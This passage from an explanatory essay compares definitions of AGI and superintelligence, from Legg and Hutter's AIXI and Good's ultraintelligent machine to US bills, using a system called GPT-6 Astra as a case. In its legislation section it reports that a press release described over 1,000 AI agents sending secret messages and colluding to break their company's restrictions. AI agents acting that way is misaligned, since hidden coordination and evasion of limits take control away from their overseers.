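The pigeon example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw, which is that behaviour alone reveals nothing about whether the process behind it is sound. We know that pigeons are limited because they fail at other tasks, and the news experiment also found its difference by looking at behaviour, in cases where the evidence was poor. Both are reasons to test AI systems on a wider range of tasks, including stranger ones. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is some evidence of the flexibility that Quattrociocchi and colleagues find missing. It doesn't address their objection that models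 lack persistent goals and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

Two of their other points are weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how firms use the models as well as on what the models can do. They also treat economic definitions of AGI as a later weakening of the idea. But Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was about replacing people in industrial and military operations, so the term's history is no reason to prefer the cognitive definition to the economic one.

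Marcus has also switched standards. He co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of one well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, which require far more. Forrester complains that critics who do this move the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. The complaint is fair, though Astra would probably fail the easier standard too.

Information Age asked two Australian specialists about OpenAI's claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, promised to eat a hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This assumes a definition like Legg's, under which a single failure is enough to disqualify a system. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans,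 at what, and with what tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to support that judgement, but the same problem would prevent anyone from establishing that Astra falls short of AGI.

### One system, ten verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra. "Not measured" means that the existing results don't settle the matter.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
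|---|---|---|
| General, at any level of skill | attempts almost any task that someone can put into words | yes |
| Expert performance in several fields | 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems; record scores in several sciences | yes |
| Median skilled adult on nearly all mental tasks ("Competent AGI") | nobody has fixed the list of tasks | not measured |
| Everything people can typically do mentally | what it learns in a session is lost afterwards | no |
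| 100% on the ten abilities of a well-educated adult | no published total, but the same gap in memory rules out 100% | no |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people | fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3; most skills untested | not measured |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on office workflows, 59.3% on professional tasks; most occupations untested | not measured |
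| Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | fails many office tasks and has no body | no |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | none, one or two | no |
| World economy grows by 10% a year | growth is far below that | no |

Two of the refusals to call these systems AGI rest on memory, and they hold only if we judge the model without software that keeps notes for it. Brockman would include that software in the judgment. An employer might settle the matter by giving Astra the software and a job for three months, then checking whether it still made the mistakes of its first week.

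Some of the evidence is also disputed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts. For ARC-AGI-3, this objection applies partly to the 99.9% from OpenAI's adapter, but much less to the 62.7% from the standard harness. The leading models of November 2026 scored between 97% and 100% on the same games. These scores do not change the verdict on learning, because the games cover only a few of the skills that people can learn.

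### Whether to drop the word

The term AGI may do more harm than good if one system can get three different verdicts. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took this view in early 2025. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, he says of AI models, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent". Chatbots had already made it easier for students to cheat, and scientists were using other AI tools to create potentially life-saving molecules, even though there was no agreement on AGI. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well it does a particular task and what that costs.

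Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more radical claim: "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker adds four things. These are a family of tasks, a distribution μ that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, time and other resources. The generality of a system A is then its average performance over tasks τ drawn from that distribution:

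G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of tasks that fit into one session and 20% of tasks that depend on remembering earlier sessions, and the pass mark for AGI is 80%.

- If 10% of tasks need memory, the system scores 87.5% and passes.
- If 20% need it, the system scores 80% and just passes.
- If 21% need it, the system scores 79.25% and fails.
- If 30% need it, the system scores 72.5% and fails.

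The system is the same throughout. Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, as the step from 20% to 21% does here, and concludes that no system can be an AGI under every mix.

The need to specify the tasks seems undeniable, and it explains much of the table. The fragility of the verdict is less worrying. Moving one task in a hundred from the first kind to the second reversed the verdict but changed the score by less than a point. With any pass mark, a small change in score can reverse the verdict on a system close to it. This is a reason to publish the score and the mix of tasks, and to give the verdict less weight.

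Majumdar also applies Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to show that no program could correctly decide for every possible system whether it is an AGI. People can still gather good evidence about Astra. The same theorem rules out a program that decides whether any given piece of software will do its job, yet engineers test particular programs every day.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, would keep the term AGI but examine each definition before anyone relies on it. The paper scores families of definitions on five criteria, then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones tested this method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On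 evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels, psychological tests or efficient learning, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the paper acknowledges that another person might get different results. The trial's evidence on efficient learning is also out of date. At the time, the best competition entry had scored 24% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The questions about authority are still useful. In 2019, they would have exposed the problem with the Microsoft clause, for which OpenAI both supplied the definition and appointed itself to apply it. They also apply to September's claims, since Brockman and Huang both work for companies that gain if current systems count as AGI.

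The term "AGI" is useful even without an agreed threshold, because nearly every definition in the table implies that a system which remembers more, makes fewer errors and learns faster is closer to AGI. Researchers could agree on that for twenty years without agreeing on what counts as reaching it. However, the definitions lead to different priorities before that point. A company that aims at expert performance will put its effort into mathematics and science, while one that aims at the abilities of an ordinary adult should work on memory first, even if its scores on hard problems don't improve.

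The choice of definition becomes urgent when a payment, a licence or a law depends on whether AGI has arrived. People drafting such conditions would do better to avoid the term "AGI" and specify the tasks, the people the system is compared with, the budget and who judges the result.

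## What superintelligence means

Much of the argument over GPT-6 Astra was about which people to compare it with, and on which tasks. A definition of superintelligence has to specify both, as well as how far a system must surpass people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale of intelligence that avoids all three questions because it does not compare systems with people.

### A scale without people

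An IQ score places someone within a group of people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the whole range shifts as technology improves. They started from experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and reduced them to one idea: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

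Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

- **The agent, π,** is whatever chooses the actions. It could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Only its behaviour counts.
- **An environment, μ,** takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example from Legg and Hutter, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for guessing the number of heads.
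- **The set E** contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **The expected reward, V,** is the total that the agent will earn in that environment on average. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **The complexity, K,** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, the "reference machine".
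- **The weight, 2^(−K),** halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The formula needs weights because the number of environments is infinite, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the next one, and 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well in simple environments, so giving simple environments more weight rewards the agent for reasoning well.

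*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. One reason to doubt this motivation is that preferring simple explanations makes sense when the evidence leaves several open, but it does not follow that success in simple environments matters more. Running a hospital takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so the formula gives it a tiny fraction of the weight it gives noughts and crosses.

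To see how the sum works, suppose that only three environments exist and that their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

- Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60.
- Agent B scores 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55.

Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does better in two environments out of three.

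With the full set of environments, the scale ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward does better, one that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, and one that plans a step ahead scores highest of these. Deep Blue ranks below even the simple table-keeper, because it gets little reward outside chess, and chess is complex enough to have little weight in the score. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They wonder whether some learning programs might outscore us, since much of the human brain is set up to handle input from human senses.

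### AIXI, the top of the scale

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described in 2000. At every step AIXI does three things:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. Before any evidence comes in, the probability of each one depends on 2^(−K), so simple worlds start out more likely.
2. It compares each hypothesis with everything it has observed, and raises the probability of those that predicted the observations well.
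3. It works through every possible course of future actions and responses, averages the expected reward over all the hypotheses, and takes the action that begins the best plan.

AIXI gets the highest score by definition, because it maximises the same weighted average that defines the score. It does not have to be the best agent in each environment. AIXI starts out knowing nothing, so it would probably lose its first game of chess to any competent program while it was still working out the rules. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that because AIXI is a method of learning, it is fair to compare it with the method that trains a language model, or to compare the trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, and they include Legg and Hutter.

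Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take an impractical amount of computing.

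AIXI is therefore impossible even in principle, but that doesn't rule out superintelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that programs can come as close to AIXI's score as you like. Their proof uses a program that has memorised AIXI's actions up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter. An engineer couldn't write this program without already knowing those actions. Genewein and colleagues describe more natural approximations, which improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence.

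AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI agent, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by letting agents reason about worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

### The ranking depends on the reference machine

Complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. On a different computer, the shortest programs for the three environments in the example might be 3, 2 and 1 bits long, which would reverse the weights.

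- Agent A now scores 0.9/8 + 0.4/4 + 0.4/2 = 0.41.
- Agent B now scores 0.5/8 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/2 = 0.66.

B is now the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with the help of an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that interpreter. For many purposes this change hardly matters. In sequence prediction, for example, it adds only a fixed number of mistakes. But K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a change of two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A change of 100 bits could alter a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

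Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that using a different reference machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the effect could be large.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any rule of behaviour that a program could follow. If the rule is "do nothing", they consider an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and gives no reward ever again once it does something else. They describe a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight. An AIXI built on that machine does nothing as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing nothing. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that the punishment is imaginary.

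An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights, and any program, including one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum when a suitably chosen machine supplies them. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has managed to define a "natural" machine that we could use instead of these rigged ones. One mathematician tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to admit only machines that can run the programs of some ordinary machine with a short interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. The rule might also fail to exclude the rigged machines, because making AIXI obey the dogma whenever it expects a reward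 above 0.001 requires ordinary programs to be only ten bits longer on the rigged machine.

We also cannot avoid the weights by counting one agent as more intelligent only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of weights can still keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

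The objection defeats the claim that universal intelligence is objective, but it doesn't rule out every use of the measure. Similarly, some exams can be passed without any ability, but that doesn't make all exams equally good. It means that someone has to choose the questions. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people who find "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. This would make the score more relevant, but it would give up some of AIXI's guarantees and make the measure depend on human interests, which it was designed to avoid.

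They use the scale mainly to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions without sharp boundaries. The formula sets no threshold for superintelligence, so every author has relied on a comparison with people to define one.

### Better than any person

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with the best individual at each activity. It has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at writing novels, so its combined abilities would exceed those of anyone who has ever lived. Good included every activity partly because designing machines is one of them, and the argument for an intelligence explosion starts from that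 ability.

No machine could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because a careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nothing can far surpass perfect play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, except where there is little room to improve on human performance. Prediction means working out what will happen, and steering means finding actions that bring about a chosen result. These two terms replace a long list of faculties and cover both physics and persuasion.

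Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, set a much lower bar. "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) discusses the creation of intelligence greater than human, but doesn't specify what tasks it must perform or how much greater it must be. This intelligence could be a machine, but it could also come from linking people closely to computers or from biologically improving the brain. Vinge distinguished a weak form, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form that is qualitatively better. A dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight. Vinge expected the technology for superhuman intelligence by 2023, but that forecast is hard to judge without criteria for what the intelligence must be able to do.

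The top level of Morris and colleagues' grid requires a system to beat every human on most tasks, even if only slightly. This standard falls between Vinge's definition and Good's in strictness.

The size of the margin matters in practice, but it has a clear meaning in only a few fields. In chess, "far better" can be measured: a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the points in a long match. No such scale exists for writing history or running a city. Good, and Yudkowsky and Soares, require a large margin but don't say how to measure it.

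### Better than a whole research field

All these definitions compare the system with individual people, but much of what humans can do, such as designing an airliner, is beyond any one person. A system could be better than any individual engineer and still be worse at designing airliners than a company that employs 50,000 engineers.

Genewein and colleagues therefore compare superintelligence with groups. They define AGI as a system that performs at about the human median on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence has to exceed the best that a large, well-coordinated group of experts could achieve on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Where one person would do better than a group, as a poet might when writing a sonnet, the system has to outperform that person.

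More concretely, Genewein and colleagues say the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. They liken this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also need less time, perhaps a tenth as much or less. If there were 30,000 experts, they would do 300,000 years of work in total, and the system would have about a year to do better. Genewein and colleagues also count millions of copies of a system working in parallel as one superintelligence.

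Genewein and colleagues fix the experts' technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more. A structural engineer with modern software can check designs that were out of reach in 1950, and one with a 2026 AI system can do still more. If the experts could always use the latest technology, the standard would rise with every advance in AI. In the extreme case, they could spend nine years building a superintelligence and the tenth asking it for the answer, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough to build one starting from 2010, before the modern boom in neural networks. History supports them, since the actual AI field started from the same technology and had got as far as GPT-3 by 2020.

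The choice of 2010 is otherwise arbitrary, and nobody could run the test, because tens of thousands of experts will not give up ten years and every tool invented since 2010. The group is also idealized, since real research fields duplicate work, quarrel and follow fashions. The closest practical substitute is a problem that a large field has long failed to solve, but few problems have had that much effort, and solving one would not show that a system could outperform the group at virtually all tasks. The threshold is most useful for showing how much capability some people mean by "superintelligence".

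Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", which a system passes if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Chess shows how this differs from beating people. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone, because the human noticed things that the program missed. Today a human partner adds practically nothing to the best programs.

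The obsolescence test needs no fixed year, because the people can use the system itself along with anything else they have. Genewein and colleagues prefer the fixed-year test because obsolescence may be a far higher bar, since people might still add something long after a system had overtaken them. They also object that the name suggests people would have no role left, when someone would still have to decide which results were worth having. But the obsolescence test is more practical in one respect, because a company could give the same problems to a system alone and to the system with a team of experts, and compare the results next month.

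The gap between outperforming every person and outperforming every group may be smaller than it looks, because a developer with one system better than any engineer can usually run thousands of copies of it. Whether the copies outperform a corporation depends on how well they divide work, share findings and catch each other's mistakes. A forecast for one threshold can be used for the other only if those problems of organisation are easy to solve.

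### Superintelligence in law

Lawmakers have set the bar far lower. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
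- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The ability requirement in S. 2938 describes AGI, since a system that only equalled people would meet it, and the bill doesn't specify which people. Its definition of superintelligence differs from AGI only in the requirement about escaping control, which concerns danger more than intelligence. A machine that far outperformed every living scientist but could not alter itself would not qualify.

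The definition in that bill matters little because the main duties would fall on developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for testing or pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely to arise and draw up options for dealing with it, including nationalisation.

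The definition of superintelligence matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy one, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban.

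The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill has appeared in several versions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release announcing the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". OpenAI has used nearly the same words, "generally smarter than humans", to describe AGI. According to a paraphrase in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text that the sponsors then introduced defines a superintelligence as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

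These differences could decide whether a product is legal. GPT-6 Astra matches experts in several fields, so a prosecutor could argue that it already meets the summary's wording. Nobody has measured whether it beats people in most domains. The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to qualify. A model that falls short only because it retains nothing between sessions might therefore count, if adding note-keeping software would be enough.

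Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Either of the bill's tests is enough alone, whereas S. 2938 requires a system to have all the characteristics it lists. A narrow system that could design and release a plague might therefore be a superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill, even if it couldn't do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

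According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. This looks right for the precursor characteristics, because the sponsors' press release describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that sent each other secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to ban such systems, but then its title is misleading, because those agents would not be superintelligent under most of the definitions above.

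The bill's temporary pause avoids the problem by applying to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, whereas they may not know how a system compares with people until they have built it. But the number is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

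### Petitions, companies and a president

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also calls for a prohibition. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its demand that the ban stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Statement defines superintelligence in its preamble, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Good's definition and sets a far higher bar than either bill. Someone could consistently sign the Statement and oppose the Sanders and Casar bill because it would ban AGI as well.

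Companies use the word more loosely. In a 2023 post on governance, OpenAI's leaders described superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", so any uncertainty about what AGI means also applies to their description. As an illustration, they wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This resembles Genewein and colleagues' comparison with a large organisation, but it doesn't require the systems to cover virtually all tasks.

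In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He described an assistant that helps people reach their goals and be better friends, but did not specify how capable it would have to be. The same year, Microsoft described a path to "medical superintelligence", meaning a system very good at diagnosis and related clinical work, which would be narrow however good it became.

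The loosest use comes from President Donald Trump, who said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reports. By that definition, every chatbot is a superintelligence, so superintelligence already exists.

An argument that superintelligence is feasible may therefore hold for one definition but not another. Evidence that machines can surpass the best person in each field supports the feasibility of Good's ultraintelligent machine, but does not show that they can outperform an entire profession. Evidence that they can equal people in most fields would be enough to meet the definition in the early summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, but not the one in S. 2938, which also requires autonomy and a potential to escape control. The table lists what each definition requires.

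| Definition | Who or what the system must surpass | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, universal intelligence | nobody; AIXI marks the top | all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | no threshold |
| Good (1965) | every individual, however clever | all intellectual activities | far |
| Vinge (1993) | human intelligence | not stated | any margin |
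| Morris and colleagues, top level | every individual | most tasks on a list that nobody has fixed | any margin |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | every individual | almost all prediction and steering with room for improvement | much |
| Genewein and colleagues, fixed-year test | tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | virtually all | reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time |
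| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | must equal itself plus a large group of people | general intelligence overall | people add virtually nothing |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly |
| OpenAI (2023) | AGI | not stated | dramatically |
| U.S. Senate, S. 2938 | unspecified humans | most domains or tasks | equality is enough, with autonomy and a potential to escape control |
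| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | unspecified humans | a broad range | equality is enough; or able to disempower humanity |
| Ban bill as introduced, in Stan's paraphrase | unspecified humans | most domains or tasks | any margin; or able to destroy or disempower humanity |

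## Why human ability need not be the limit

Most definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people, but that doesn't make human ability a limit on what machines can do. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have given different reasons for thinking that no law of physics, logic or computation keeps machines near the human level.

### From the brain to a machine

David Chalmers set out the most explicit argument in *The Singularity* (2010), which distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents this.

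AI systems can be strong at some tasks and weak at others, so it is doubtful that one scale of intelligence fits every system. Chalmers shows that the argument for superintelligence doesn't need such a scale. It requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, and that this ability is linked to the other abilities we care about.

Chalmers supports the first step mainly with an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce the person's behavior.

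1. The brain is a machine, because it consists of parts that obey natural laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation that behaves like a human is a human-level AI.

Searle would reply that the emulation might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, as Morris and colleagues do. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes, since the emulation argument does not require an ordinary computer.

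The first premise is the most vulnerable in principle. It would be false if something non-physical affected what people do and no artificial system could copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for this stronger claim. Doubts about the second premise are more about how long emulation would take. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers critics who thought the brain too complex. He guesses that simulating its cells and their connections might take until 2100, the rest of its structure another century, and a body and surroundings a century more. Even if these guesses are far too low, emulation would still be possible in principle.

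Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve would live on such a planet, so we can infer little about the odds from the fact that it happened here. Chalmers now gives the argument a secondary role. Octopuses are some evidence against extreme luck, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. The objection also matters less to whether such intelligence is possible than to whether it is attainable. A single success, however lucky, proves that natural processes can produce intelligence, but we can't infer from it how long engineers would have to search.

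Neither argument depends on Bostrom. Chalmers takes the meaning of "emulation" from a report that Bostrom co-wrote, but doubts the report's suggestion that emulation could be decades away.

### The step past human level

A perfect emulation of an average brain would have average intelligence. Making an emulation more accurate would make it more like the person it copies, but no cleverer than them. Emulation therefore supports the claim that machines can equal people, but gives little evidence about whether they can surpass them.

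Chalmers argues from human-level AI to AI+ using the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning seems extendible, because once it has produced a human-level system, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An emulation could also help indirectly if researchers ran it faster, altered it or studied it to find out how thinking works. The case for AI+ rests on the premise that AI will come from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to an extendible method.

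Someone could reject this premise by arguing that human intelligence is at or near a maximum. It might be the highest level possible, or it might be a local maximum, where any small change to the mind would reduce intelligence even though a very different mind could be more intelligent. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit. He adds that minds can vary in so many ways that some series of small changes would probably increase intelligence, and that designers, unlike evolution, can move directly to a very different design. Chalmers presents these as arguments from plausibility.

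A more specific worry, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, applies to systems that learn from human writing. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as it gets now, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If today's models are in the same position relative to the science of 2200, training on more human text would bring them to the limit of human knowledge but not beyond it.

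Systems that learn from results can escape this limit, at least in some fields. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, so its skill did not depend on the quality of human games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a physicist has to test a new concept against evidence from the world. The extension premise is therefore strongest where a machine can check its own answers, and weaker where checking them requires experiments or human judgment.

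The last step, from AI+ to AI++, depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. For illustration, he supposes that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence.

- If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th passes the mark.
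- If the gains halve each time, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person, whose design ability was only somewhat lower, could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. These are good objections, and they leave AI++ with little support from this part of the argument. They don't affect AI+, which needs only one modest extension of the method.

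Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and argues instead from speed and numbers. He considers a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Even if this being never had a better idea than a human genius could have, Chalmers would compare the gap between it and us to the gap between a human and a dog.

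### The room that physics leaves

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for part of what any computer does. According to Landauer's principle, as Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) states it, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is

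1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. That would pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

To compare this limit with the brain, we need an estimate of how much computation the brain's abilities require. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. One is to add up the computation needed to simulate the brain's parts. A fairly simple model of a neuron takes 13 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of activity, so 10¹¹ neurons take about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cruder model gives 10¹³, and a more detailed one gives 10¹⁷. Estimates for the connections between neurons cover the same range. Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second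 are enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are necessary at under 10%.

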